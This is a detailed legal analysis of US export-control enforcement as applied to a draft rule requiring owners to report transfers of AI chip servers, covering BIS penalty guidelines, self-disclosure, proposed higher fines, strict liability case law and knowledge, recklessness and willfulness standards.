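Few violations lead to the maximum, and many lead to no fine at all. Under the guidelines it revised in September 2024, BIS often closes cases of simple carelessness or good-faith misreading with a no-action letter or a warning letter, unless there are aggravating factors (BIS 2024). BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists 455 warning letters and 53 completed administrative enforcement actions. Civil penalties totaled $108 million, including $95 million from Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip-design tools to restricted Chinese parties.

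If BIS decides on a fine, the director of its Office of Export Enforcement must first decide whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation. The director gives the most weight to whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, how much it knew about the conduct, and how much harm the violation did or could have done to national security and foreign policy. BIS then works out a base penalty, which also depends on whether the company came forward. For one missing report on the 120 servers, the base would be:

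| Type of case | Base penalty if the sale counts | Base penalty if there is no transaction value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | Up to $18 million | No clear figure |
| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to $36 million | No clear figure |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | Up to $36 million | Up to $187,237 |
| Egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to $72 million | Up to $374,474 |

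The last column has gaps because BIS calculates the base penalty for non-egregious cases entirely from the transaction value. It evidently wrote the guidelines with shipments in mind. BIS would need a different method to set penalties for reporting failures, such as set amounts that rise with the delay.

The column based on the sale price has a different problem. A reseller who forgot to file and got caught has the same upper limit, $36 million, as one who lied and later confessed. BIS can still treat the two very differently, because each figure is only an upper limit on the base penalty, which the agency then adjusts for other factors. But a forgetful reseller has to rely on BIS's discretion, and the guidelines expressly give companies no right to any particular settlement.

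Several of those factors would help the forgetful reseller. BIS considers whether the company had a compliance program, how much export experience it had, and whether it has broken the rules before. It gives credit for fixing the cause of the violation and for exceptional cooperation. It also treats related clerical errors as one mistake, which should protect a clerk who enters the same wrong address in 120 rows.

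The harm factor could work against even an innocent filer, because BIS considers potential harm and the sensitivity of the goods. Advanced AI chips are among the most sensitive commercial goods it controls. But under the guidelines, BIS reduces a penalty if it would probably have approved a license for the transaction. A transfer report is not a license application, but BIS could similarly ask whether it would have objected to the transfer had it known. It would very probably not have objected to the Malaysian company's move.

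### What self-disclosure is worth

A voluntary self-disclosure halves the upper limit for the base penalty, and in most cases the actual reduction seems to be larger. A BIS official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Had Discussions About Increasing Statute of Limitations for Export Violations* (2025) said penalties are often "way, way lower" for companies that report themselves, and that most of the time there is no penalty. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that BIS has resolved nearly all disclosures with no-action or warning letters.

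The penalties in the exceptions vary widely. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker, disclosed 74 shipments worth about $17.1 million to a Chinese company on the Entity List and paid $500,000, or 3 percent of their value. Integra Technologies disclosed $6.67 million in shipments to Russian users and paid $3.3 million, about half. Exyte disclosed $2.8 million in transfers and paid $1.5 million, slightly more than half. At the same percentages, the penalty on a $36 million sale would be between $1 million and $19 million. All three companies had sent goods to restricted parties, so a reseller whose only violation was a missing report should pay considerably less.

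A late transfer report might not count as a self-disclosure, even if it is complete. A self-disclosure must go to the Office of Export Enforcement and meet the requirements of a separate section of the EAR. A reseller who emails its spreadsheet on 20 May without mentioning the missed deadline has filed a late report but may not have disclosed a violation. If the reseller notices the mistake and deliberately says nothing, BIS may treat the silence as an aggravating factor, provided the violation is significant. It would be simpler if the reporting rule treated any complete late report as a disclosure, as long as it arrives before BIS asks about the sale.

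BIS's antiboycott rules, which require US companies to report quarterly any requests to join certain foreign boycotts, offer a rough guide to amounts. BIS settled one case under these rules in fiscal year 2025, for $44,750. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts three more settlements in the first half of 2026 and notes that all the recent cases involved self-disclosures. These settlements may not involve missed reports, because the rules also prohibit some kinds of participation in boycotts, and BIS uses separate penalty guidelines for them. Still, $44,750 is a more realistic figure for a first missed report than anything in the millions.

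BIS sometimes seeks the maximum penalty. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments to a Chinese chipmaker. BIS described this as the statutory maximum of twice the value of the transactions. BIS might also seek the maximum for the missing report if the reseller's buyer turned out to be a front for a Chinese military laboratory, especially if it could not prove that the sale itself was illegal.

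### Losing a license or the right to trade

A foreign reseller with no assets in the United States might ignore a fine, but losing access to American chips would be harder to ignore. ECRA lets Commerce revoke a violator's licenses or ban it from exporting, reexporting or transferring controlled items. Revocation matters little to a reseller that never had a license, but a ban, which BIS imposes through a denial order, could end its business in AI servers. Section 4819(c) sets no maximum length for a ban.

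BIS can also limit a denial order to certain products, countries or customers, or suspend it on conditions. Its guidelines provide for settlements without a fine when a violation is not egregious and did no serious harm to national security. In such a settlement, the company accepts a suspended denial order and agrees to train its staff or improve its controls. This would suit a small data center company that had never heard of the reporting rule. The company would learn the rule, and BIS could activate the order if it failed to report again.

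Other sanctions fall between a warning and a ban. The 2021 settlement required FLIR to audit its export controls for the year before the order and again for the year after. If FLIR failed to complete the audits or pay the fine, BIS could deny its export privileges for a year. BIS can also bar lawyers, freight forwarders and other agents from representing clients before it. That power would become more important if small resellers hired agents to file their transfer reports, because one dishonest agent could file false reports for dozens of companies.

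A company has a right to a hearing before Commerce imposes any of the civil penalties in section 4819(c). BIS starts the process with a charging letter, and the company has 30 days to answer. If it doesn't, the administrative law judge may treat the charges as true and recommend a sanction without a hearing. A small reseller abroad could therefore lose its right to trade in American chips because it didn't understand the letter and failed to answer in time.

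### Proposals to raise the maximum

David Peters, the assistant secretary who runs export enforcement at BIS, argued in written testimony to a House subcommittee in February 2026 that ECRA's fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Peters, 2026). He compared ECRA's fixed sum of about $374,000 with the law on arms exports, which allows about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction, and invited Congress to consider the right level. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies too often treat the penalties as "a mere cost of doing business".

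Representative Keith Self had already introduced a bill that would raise the fixed sum from $300,000 to $1.2 million and the alternative from twice to four times the value of the violation (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026 (wtfvote.us, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*). In June, Senator John Kennedy introduced a bill in the Senate to increase the same penalties (wtfvote.us, *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*).

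Under Self's bill, the maximum penalty for the reseller's missing report would be $144 million if it can be based on the sale price, or $1.2 million if it can't. If each server counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $144 million on either reading, because four times the $300,000 price of a server is also $1.2 million. If each chip counted separately, it would be more than $1.1 billion.

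The comparison with arms exports is not very persuasive for AI servers. The current maximum of twice the value of a sale already exceeds the $1.2 million that Peters cited for arms once the sale is worth more than $600,000, the price of two servers. For an illegal sale of 120 servers, the maximum is sixty times Peters's figure. A higher fixed sum would matter mainly for cheap goods and for violations with no transaction value, which may include missing reports. Congress would therefore more than triple the maximum for a reporting mistake but only double it for a large illegal sale.

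Under BIS's current guidelines, the bill would have less effect on careless companies than these figures suggest. The base penalty in a non-egregious case would stay the same because it depends on the transaction value, not the statutory maximum. In an egregious case, the base penalty would rise with the maximum, even if the company disclosed the violation itself.

Congress is also considering giving BIS more time to bring cases over export violations, for which the limit is generally five years. Sanctions violations had the same limit until April 2024, when Congress extended it to ten years for the main sanctions laws (Braverman and Wong 2024). A BIS official told exporters in March 2025 that the agency had discussed a longer period for export violations, and by April 2026 Alvarez & Marsal described BIS as seeking ten years.

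The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8202* (2026), from Representatives Ryan Mackenzie and Joaquin Castro, would make that change. The Lobby's *H.R. 8202* records another committee vote of 44 to 0. BIS would have ten years from the violation to issue its charging letter in a civil case, according to the bill summary *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*.

The extra years would matter more for missing reports than for most violations, because BIS may learn of the sale only when the servers are found somewhere they shouldn't be. If a reseller missed a report due on 30 April 2027 and BIS discovered the sale in 2033, BIS could still fine the reseller under the bill, but not under the present limit. But honest companies would have to keep proof of filing for ten years, long after most AI servers are obsolete.

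The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that if BIS more aggressively punishes companies that disclose their own violations, companies may prefer to handle violations internally. Higher penalties raise the same concern. Less disclosure would be especially harmful for transfer reports, because BIS relies on the owner to report the sale. Companies may also get less help avoiding mistakes. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) that penalties have been rising while government training and outreach have slowed.

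CSIS described the legislation to raise fines as still pending in September. The annual defense bill could include it, but as of 6 December it was unclear whether the final text would. Political Wire did not say which chip bills Senator Scott endorsed, but Kennedy's penalty bill is before Scott's committee.

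## Civil liability without proof of fault

BIS can generally impose a civil penalty under ECRA without proving that a company knew it was breaking the law or was even careless. The reseller that never reported its 120-server sale would be liable whether it hid the sale or had never heard of the rule. Its state of mind would affect only the size of the penalty and whether prosecutors could bring criminal charges.

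Lawyers infer that civil liability requires no proof of fault from the offenses that do mention a state of mind, since the U.S. Code does not state the rule outright. Paragraph (a)(2)(E), on dealing in goods connected with a violation, applies only to people with "knowledge" of the violation, and paragraph (a)(2)(G) bans acts done "with intent to evade" the rules. Paragraphs (F), on false statements, and (H), on missing reports, contain no such words, and the civil penalty provision does not either. The criminal penalty provision, by contrast, covers people who act "willfully". When Congress puts a word in one part of a statute and leaves it out of another, courts usually presume the omission was deliberate.

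The words "fail or refuse" in (H) support the same conclusion, because refusing is a choice but a person can fail to do something by forgetting. Paragraph (F) is less clear, because falsifying and concealing are ordinarily deliberate. But it separately bans false or misleading statements, which someone can make in good faith.

### Iran Air v. Kugelman

The leading case began in August 1985, when Iran Air ordered three signal generators, used to test aircraft communications equipment, from the German affiliate of Fluke, an American manufacturer. Iran Air wrote on the order that the generators would go on to Tehran. Neither the German company nor its Dutch affiliate had any in stock, so the generators came from the United States. The invoices between the Fluke companies included a warning that the US had licensed the goods only for Germany, but the invoice to Iran Air did not. The airline shipped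 them to Iran without the reexport license it needed.

Five years later, the Commerce Department charged Iran Air with causing an unlicensed reexport. An administrative law judge twice dismissed the charge, reasoning that the law penalized only knowing violations. The acting under secretary, who made the department's final decision, disagreed, fined the airline the maximum of $100,000 and suspended its export privileges.

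In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), an opinion by then-Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the D.C. Circuit accepted Commerce's reading that the export statute of the time allowed civil penalties without proof of fault. The statute set criminal penalties for knowing and willful violations, but its civil penalty clause did not mention a state of mind. Commerce had also deleted the word "knowingly" from its own regulation in 1980. And Congress had let the department vary civil penalties with the violator's culpability, which makes sense if violators with very little culpability can still be penalized. The court found the statute's text and history unclear, so it deferred to Commerce's reading because that reading was reasonable.

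The court nevertheless threw out the penalty because the under secretary had given no reason for imposing the maximum, when the administrative law judge had thought the airline's mistakes deserved a warning at most. Commerce had to explain the amount even though it did not have to prove fault.

*Iran Air* is weaker authority today than it was in 1993. It concerned an unlicensed shipment under an earlier statute, not a missing report under ECRA. The court also relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024.

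Judge Laurence Silberman's concurring opinion describes how banks were fined for missing a new reporting rule. In 1980, the Treasury Department extended its currency reporting rules to foreign currency transactions involving domestic banks. Many banks apparently overlooked the change, and in 1985 Treasury began seeking large fines. By 1988, it had collected $16 million from 38 banking organizations. Silberman concluded that the fines had been improper because the banking statute allowed civil penalties only for willful violations. ECRA's civil penalty clause has no such limit, so chip owners who overlooked a new BIS rule could not argue that their violations had to be willful.

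### Later rulings

The most important decision under ECRA itself is the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). BIS had charged FedEx with 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to recipients on the Entity List. According to BIS, FedEx's software flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched the one on the list, even when the address was nearly identical. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle and later sued, arguing that nobody can aid or abet a violation unknowingly. The court rejected the argument because Congress had required knowledge or intent in (E) and (G) but not in the aiding-and-abetting clause. It also relied on *Iran Air* and on Congress's 2018 decision to keep BIS's existing regulations in force, long after BIS had begun reading that clause to impose strict liability.

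ECRA exempts Commerce from the ordinary form of judicial review, so FedEx had to prove that the department had plainly exceeded its powers. The court called such a challenge "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and it did not have to decide whether strict liability was the best reading of the Act. A reseller contesting a penalty for a missing report would probably face the same test, so BIS's position looks fairly safe even without *Chevron*.

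Two years later, the same court took a narrower view of aiding and abetting under two farm-import laws. Foreign sellers had mailed meat products and lime leaves to Amazon's warehouses in violation of import rules, and the Agriculture Department fined Amazon $1 million. In *Amazon Services LLC v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2024), the D.C. Circuit set aside the fine because aiding and abetting ordinarily requires conscious, culpable participation. The court distinguished the FedEx case partly because export controls are closely tied to national security.

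*Amazon* would not help the reseller much. The company conceded that the department could hold importers strictly liable, and the reseller is in the importer's position because the draft rule puts the reporting duty directly on it. A freight forwarder that BIS accused of helping to cause the missing report would have a better argument, although the FedEx decision would still be against it.

BIS's rulings also treat most export violations as strict liability offenses. In a 2009 case about a man who took a boat to Cuba for a regatta, BIS's *Final Decision and Order* described the general ban on violating the EAR, "like most of the violation provisions", as a strict liability offense. It added that even a temporary trip counted as an export. Under the draft chip rule, a company could likewise be liable for lending servers to a customer for a one-week trial.

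The rulings on false statements are less conclusive. BIS's *Nordic Maritime Pte. Ltd. and Morten Innhaug* (2020) concerned a company that used American survey equipment in Iranian waters and told BIS that the equipment's owner had never mentioned an export license. The administrative law judge required BIS to prove only that it was conducting an investigation and that the company had made a false or misleading statement during it, not that the company knew the statement was false. Nordic would also have lost under a knowledge requirement, because the owner had sent it a written warning and a copy of the license. In BIS's *Manoj Bhayana, Respondent; Final Decision and Order* (2011), a salesman who gave investigators a forged test certificate admitted knowing that it contained false information.

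An honest reseller that repeated a buyer's lie could therefore argue that neither ruling decided its case. It would probably lose, given the wording of (F), but it would have a stronger argument than a reseller that filed nothing.

Even under strict liability, BIS must prove that the violation more likely than not happened, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. In a 2007 case against the company Megatech, the administrative law judge found that BIS had not met that standard on a false-statement charge. For a missing transfer report, BIS would need evidence of the sale, the number of servers and the absence of a filing.

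### Fair notice

Due process under the Fifth Amendment limits strict liability, because the government cannot penalize a company under a rule that does not give fair notice of what it requires. In May 2014, Exxon signed eight contracts with the Russian oil company Rosneft. The US had sanctioned Rosneft's president, Igor Sechin, but not the company itself, and Sechin signed for Rosneft. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, fined Exxon $2 million for receiving a service from Sechin, namely his signatures.

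In *Exxon Mobil Corporation et al v. Mnuchin et al* (2019), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas canceled OFAC's fine against Exxon. The rules banned the "receipt" of services from a person under sanctions, but they did not explain whether Exxon received a service when Sechin signed for Rosneft. OFAC published guidance forbidding such contracts under the Russia sanctions only after Exxon had signed. The judge counted Exxon's failure to ask OFAC beforehand against it, but still ruled for Exxon because the agency is responsible for making its rules clear. JD Supra's *Court Vacates $2 Million OFAC Penalty* notes that the decision does not bind courts outside the district and involves unusual facts.

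A company can use this defense if a rule was unclear, but not if it was merely unaware of a clear rule. FedEx argued that strict liability itself raised fair-notice problems, and the D.C. Circuit disagreed. The government generally has to publish its requirements and give people a reasonable opportunity to learn them. *Exxon* therefore would not help the Malaysian company that moved its servers across the road, because the draft expressly covers such moves.

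Other owners would have a better argument where the draft is unclear, such as in its stray references to "exports" and its deadline for servers that move in batches. BIS could prevent most of these disputes by publishing worked examples before the rule takes effect.

### Arguments over strict liability

The main practical argument for strict liability is that BIS could enforce it. If BIS finds an invoice for 120 servers and no matching report, it has most of its case. If it also had to prove knowledge, it would need emails and witnesses from a company that may be in Singapore or Dubai, where American subpoenas are hard to enforce, and the company could say that nobody there had heard of the rule. Strict liability makes honest companies liable too, but BIS can take their honesty into account when it sets the penalty.

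The filer is also in the best position to prevent the violation, because it knows about its own sale and can find out what the law requires before making it. As the D.C. Circuit noted in the FedEx case, the government may reasonably place the risk on people who at least have the opportunity to inform themselves. A knowledge requirement would discourage training, since a reseller that never trained its staff would be safer from liability than one that did. But this argument covers only facts the filer can check, such as those on its invoice. A reseller has no comparable record of what the buyer plans to do next.

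A lying buyer can be hard to detect, because a front company can have a real office, a plausible website and a signed statement about where the servers will go. Supporters of strict liability could argue that the threat of a fine would make resellers screen buyers better or demand compensation if the buyer's information proves false. Some resellers would, but a promise of compensation is worth little from a company that disappears after delivery. The reseller also can't protect itself by leaving a doubtful entry blank, because an incomplete report is a violation too. The objection to strict liability is therefore convincing for information that comes from buyers.

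The breadth of the definitions is a weaker objection to liability without proof of fault. It is hard on a data center company to be liable for not reporting a move of its own servers if it didn't know such moves counted as transfers. But if liability required knowledge, a smuggler could claim the same mistake. A warning or small fixed fine for a first unknowing failure to report would protect the company without giving smugglers that excuse.

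Small firms might also leave the market. Assuming a 5 percent profit margin, the reseller would make $1.8 million on its $36 million sale but could be fined up to $72 million, 40 times its profit. A company that can handle such a sale has the resources to complete a spreadsheet, and BIS might prefer to deal with fewer, larger sellers. But cautious firms would probably leave before those that expect never to pay an American fine. The risk of losing them is a good reason to limit the penalty for honest mistakes, but not to excuse a reseller that doesn't file.

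Fear of fines could also lead companies to report every small transfer, including those below the threshold. This would do little harm if the reports were accurate lists of serial numbers, because a computer can search them easily and BIS would learn about transfers that the rule otherwise misses. Excess reporting of uncertain information would do more harm. A nervous reseller might list every company that could conceivably operate the data center, which would make it harder for BIS to identify the actual operator.

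### Splitting the standard by who controls the fact

The convincing objections to strict liability mostly concern facts that the filer learns from someone else. A better rule would apply strict liability to facts the filer controls and a negligence standard to second-hand facts.

In the 120-server sale, the reseller knows firsthand that the sale took place, its date, the serial numbers, the name on the invoice and the delivery address. It depends on the buyer to learn who will actually use the servers, who operates the data center and where the servers will go later.

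Some entries in the draft combine both types. The reseller can check that the new owner's name matches the contract, but it may not be able to find out that the named company is a front. BIS could split these entries into two questions, the first asking for the company on the contract and the delivery address, and the second for the end user and final location that the buyer has stated. A reseller that passed on a lie in good faith would have answered the second question truthfully. One that knew the buyer was lying could still be liable, because ECRA bans misleading statements as well as false ones.

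US sanctions on Iran already use a similar standard for second-hand facts. An exporter may not send goods to another country if it knows or has reason to know that they are intended for Iran. Steptoe's *Epsilon Electronics* explains that an exporter would have a defense if it could not reasonably have known. One warning sign OFAC has cited is a buyer that deals exclusively or predominantly with Iran.

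A "reason to know" standard requires more of the agency than strict liability does. In *Epsilon Electronics v. US Department of Treasury* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that OFAC did not have to prove that the goods reached Iran. But the court also found that OFAC had not adequately explained parts of its conclusion that the exporter had reason to know where its shipments were going. BIS would face similar disputes over whether a company had reason to know that a reported end user was false.

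Requiring knowledge for second-hand facts would be easier on resellers, but BIS would have to prove what someone abroad knew. Negligence depends more on what the company did, such as whether it asked where the servers were going and followed up on an odd answer. ECRA's duty to correct earlier statements already takes this approach by applying a reasonably prudent person test. BIS could also require the reseller to produce evidence of its checks, since the reseller has the records. Without that requirement, a dishonest reseller could blame every false entry on its buyer.

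### The six failures under a split standard

The table compares the reseller's likely civil liability under ECRA with its liability under the split standard.

| Failure | ECRA as it stands | Split standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never filed | Liable without fault | Liable without fault |
| Late | Liable without fault | Liable without fault |
| Incomplete: no data center operator | Liable without fault | Liable if it did not take reasonable steps to find out |
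| Wrong by mistake: miscopied serial number | Probably liable without fault | Liable without fault, with a chance to correct |
| Wrong by mistake: false address from the buyer | Probably liable without fault | Liable if reasonable checks would have exposed the lie |
| Knowingly false: wrong buyer named | Liable | Liable |
| True when filed, later out of date | Liable only if a duty to correct applies and it had enough information to notice the change | Same |

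Strict liability for missing reports needs an exception for owners who could not have known that a transfer had happened, such as a leasing company whose customer secretly moved the servers. The reporting deadline should run from the day the owner learned, or should have learned, of the move. The reseller in the 120-server sale could not use this exception, because it made the sale itself.

A similar problem arises if a report is late because the reseller is waiting for the buyer to name the data center's operator. The rule should require the reseller to file the rest of the report by 30 April, mark the operator as unknown and describe its attempts to find out. BIS would get the serial numbers on time, and an uncooperative buyer could not make the reseller miss its deadline. If the buyer still refused to answer after delivery, the refusal would be a useful warning sign for BIS.

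The split standard also makes it easier to penalize a reseller that lies. If the reseller names a company that it knows is not the buyer, BIS need only show that the name in the report differs from the name on the contract. It would have to prove knowledge only to seek a larger penalty for deliberate deception. If the reseller and the buyer put the same false name in both documents, BIS would need other evidence, such as payments from an undisclosed company, to show that the reseller at least should have noticed that the name was false.

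When a true report goes out of date, strict liability should fall on the buyer if the October move is large enough to require a report, because the buyer controls the move. The reseller might hear about it months later, perhaps through a repair request from the new address. If the rule requires former owners to correct their reports, that request could be enough to trigger the duty.

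## Knowledge, recklessness and willfulness

Civil liability for a false transfer report probably doesn't depend on what the reseller believed, but the size of the penalty and the risk of prison do. Suppose five resellers each sell 120 servers to a company that has only lent its name to the real buyer, in China. Each reports that company as the new owner. The five reports are identical, but the resellers are not:

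- The deceived reseller checked the company's registration, visited its office and found nothing odd.
- The careless reseller checked nothing. A quick search would have shown that the company was three weeks old and had no data center.
- The gambler noticed that a stranger was paying the bill, put the chance of a false buyer at about one in four, and filed anyway.
- The incurious reseller was almost certain that the buyer was false and told its staff not to ask.
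- The liar knew who the real buyer was.

### How BIS defines knowledge

In section 772.1 of the EAR, BIS defines knowledge to include both positive knowledge that something is so and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them. The test has been in the EAR since 1996, according to the law blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. The US law against foreign bribery has used the same idea since 1988 to cover companies that pay bribes through agents.

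The liar and the incurious reseller both had knowledge in this sense. The gambler probably didn't, since a one-in-four chance is hardly a high probability, though the definition gives no number. The careless reseller didn't, because they were unaware of any problem.

BIS can fine any of the five for a false report without using this definition. The definition applies to the separate offense of dealing in goods connected with a violation, and it would apply to a transfer rule if BIS used the word "know" to set the rule's standard. BIS's May 2025 policy statement on AI chips also relied on the definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

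The phrase "reason to know" can mislead anyone drafting such a rule, because the EAR uses it in two senses. Lawyers normally use it for what a person should have worked out, but Section 772.1 treats it as another way of saying "knowledge", so under that section the careless reseller had no reason to know that the buyer was false. The Treasury Department's *Knowledge* (2024), part of its rules on investment abroad, avoids this problem by listing reason to know as a separate kind of knowledge. BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*, which is also part of the EAR, uses the phrase in its normal sense. There it covers what a company should have known from readily available information and reasonable checks, so the same reseller did have reason to know.

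BIS once tried to bring the definition closer to negligence. Its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed that a company would know a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would have concluded that the fact was more likely than not. BIS argued that this was no real change, since careful companies already refused such deals. It received 18 comments, nine of them from associations, and commenters on the new definition most often said that it was a substantive change. BIS dropped the proposal in its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2006), concluding that it would neither clarify anyone's duties nor make the rules more effective.

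The 2004 proposal would also have settled what "knowledge" means in a certification, by excluding statements that something is true to the best of a person's knowledge from the EAR definition. BIS withdrew the proposal, so the question remains open. If a transfer report carried such a certification, then under the EAR definition the incurious reseller would be lying when it signed, but under the word's everyday meaning it could argue that it had signed truthfully.

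BIS can create knowledge by sending a company a "red flag" letter, which it may do when it suspects that one of the company's customers has illegally passed on the same type of item before. BIS (2024) treats the letter as notice of a high probability that a violation may occur. The gambler could not easily defend its one-in-four estimate after receiving such a letter. A company also cannot protect itself by cutting off the information that would normally reach it, which WilmerHale's *BIS Sets Higher KYC Standards for Companies and Universities* (2024) calls "self-blinding".

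### The reasonably prudent person

ECRA's duty to correct earlier statements uses a lower standard. The duty begins when a person receives information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed. Suppose that in June the careless reseller gets a repair request for the servers from an engineer at an unknown Chinese company. A prudent person would see the problem, so the duty begins even if nobody at the reseller sees it. Under the EAR's definition of knowledge, BIS would have to show that someone was actually aware of a high probability that the fact had changed.

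The prudent person test still doesn't oblige anyone to investigate, because it depends on information the reseller has received. It also fits this case badly, because the duty covers a "change" of fact and the buyer's name was false from the start. The reseller could argue that only its own understanding had changed. A transfer rule should expressly require filers to correct errors they discover later.

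### Willful violations

The standard for criminal liability is much higher. ECRA's *Penalties* section in the U.S. Code covers people who willfully commit, attempt or conspire to commit an unlawful act, and those who aid and abet one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt.

The criminal fine for a large sale can be far smaller than the civil one, which might reach $72 million for the 120 servers. A general sentencing law can raise the criminal fine to twice the gain from the crime, but the main threat is prison. A conviction also lets Commerce bar a person from exporting for up to ten years and extend the ban to companies connected with that person, so a convicted salesman could not simply start again under a new name.

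A reseller that discloses a violation to BIS can still be prosecuted. According to BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the agency may refer the violation to the Justice Department, which decides how much weight to give the disclosure.

### How much law the reseller must know

Two Supreme Court cases define the dispute over what "willfully" means. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a man used other people to buy pistols in Ohio and resold them on Brooklyn street corners without a federal dealer's license. He argued that prosecutors had not shown he knew about the license requirement. The Court upheld his conviction because he knew his conduct was unlawful, even if he didn't know which law he was breaking.

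*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) involved a gambler with a large casino debt. After learning that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000, he bought smaller cashier's checks from different banks. The Court reversed his conviction because the government had to prove that he knew it was illegal to split up the transactions, not just that he was avoiding a report. Congress later removed the willfulness requirement from that offense.

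*Ratzlaf* is closer in subject to transfer reports, but courts have generally followed *Bryan* in export cases. In *United States v. Burden* (2019), a freight forwarder had been convicted of sending rifle magazines and a grenade-launcher mount to Thailand without a license. The D.C. Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the unlicensed export was illegal, but not that he had heard of the arms-export statute or its list of controlled items. It counted six other appeals courts that took broadly the same view.

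The Seventh Circuit is stricter. In *U.S. v. Dobek* (2015), as summarized by the Illinois State Bar Association, it held that the jury should have been required to find that the exporter knew his goods were on the control list. It upheld the conviction anyway because the evidence overwhelmingly showed that he knew the aircraft part was under embargo.

These cases arose under arms-export law, but ECRA also uses "willfully", and courts would probably read it similarly. The Second Circuit had already applied the *Bryan* approach to the Iran embargo in 2004, holding that a defendant need only know he was violating the embargo.

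The disagreement matters little for false reports, since almost anyone who invents a buyer on a government form knows that doing so is unlawful. It also matters little for missing reports. Failing to report to BIS is wrong only because a rule requires a report, so a reseller can hardly know that its silence is illegal without knowing about the rule. Manufacturers could make that knowledge easier to prove by printing the reporting duty on every invoice.

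*Burden* adds a limit that would matter more in practice. The defendant said he mislabeled packages to deceive Thai customs. The court explained that intent to violate Thai import law could not prove that he willfully violated US export law. Suppose the seller hid the real buyer only to avoid local sales tax. Prosecutors could still charge it with willfully making a false report if it knew that lying to BIS was illegal. But the lie alone would not prove that it knew the sale needed an export license.

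### The general false-statement offense

Prosecutors could also charge someone who lies in a report under 18 U.S.C. 1001, the general federal law against lying to the government. It covers anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of a federal agency. The usual maximum is five years in prison. A false statement is material if it could naturally influence the agency's decision. Giving a false name for the buyer plainly meets that test, but miscopying a postcode probably doesn't. Since 2014, the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" in this law means the person knew their conduct was unlawful.

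ECRA allows four times the prison term that section 1001 does, and its ban on false statements has no express materiality requirement. Section 1001 is still useful because it doesn't depend on export law. If Congress required transfer reports in a separate statute without connecting them to ECRA, section 1001 would still cover lies in them. It is much weaker against missing reports, because its concealment clause requires a "trick, scheme, or device" and, as courts read it, a duty to disclose. A reseller that merely forgot to file would not be guilty.

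### Willful blindness

A reseller that never asked who its buyer was will say that it didn't know. The Supreme Court addressed that defense in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. A Hong Kong company had copied a French rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge. Under its test, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

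The incurious reseller meets both conditions, because it was almost certain and told its staff not to ask. If it had filed the report without giving that instruction, the second condition would be in doubt. BIS's definition is broader here because it allows awareness to be inferred from conscious disregard of known facts, even if the reseller took no step to avoid learning more.

In a criminal trial, willful blindness can replace knowledge but not willfulness, as the Second Circuit stressed in *United States v. Henry* (2018). An exporter in Queens had bought rocket materials for a customer in Taiwan, giving his supplier the name of a fictitious company to hide that a freight forwarder would receive them. He testified that he had never seen the supplier's license warnings, and his father testified to handling the emails. The judge told jurors that they could find knowledge if the exporter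 had deliberately closed his eyes, but not if he actually believed the export was lawful. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction. Under the same rule, prosecutors would have to show that the incurious reseller meant to do something unlawful.

### Two accounts of recklessness

In the standard case of recklessness, someone sees a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Courts disagree about whether someone who misses an obvious risk is also reckless.

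*Safeco Insurance v. Burr* (2007) supports an objective test for recklessness. A credit-reporting law required insurers to notify customers whose credit reports led to a worse price, and the insurers in the case had failed to do so. The Supreme Court described recklessness as running an unjustifiably high risk that is "either known or so obvious that it should be known". It found that Safeco had misread the law but was not reckless, because the text was unclear and Safeco's reading was not objectively unreasonable.

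In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court judged knowledge under the False Claims Act by what the defendants actually believed. Pharmacies had allegedly overstated their usual prices when billing government health programs. They argued that the rule was unclear and that someone could reasonably have read it their way. The Court held that a company that believed its claims were false when it submitted them cannot defend itself with a reasonable reading it came up with later. The Court left open whether a company that failed to notice an obvious risk could also meet the Act's knowledge standard.

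The choice between an objective and a subjective test affects both the law and the facts of a transfer report. Suppose a reseller privately believes that the rule requires it to name the company behind the buyer, but names only the buyer because the text is ambiguous. *Safeco* would help the reseller, but *SuperValu* would not. On the facts, a careless reseller that never noticed glaring warning signs might be liable under an objective test, but would not be under a subjective one.

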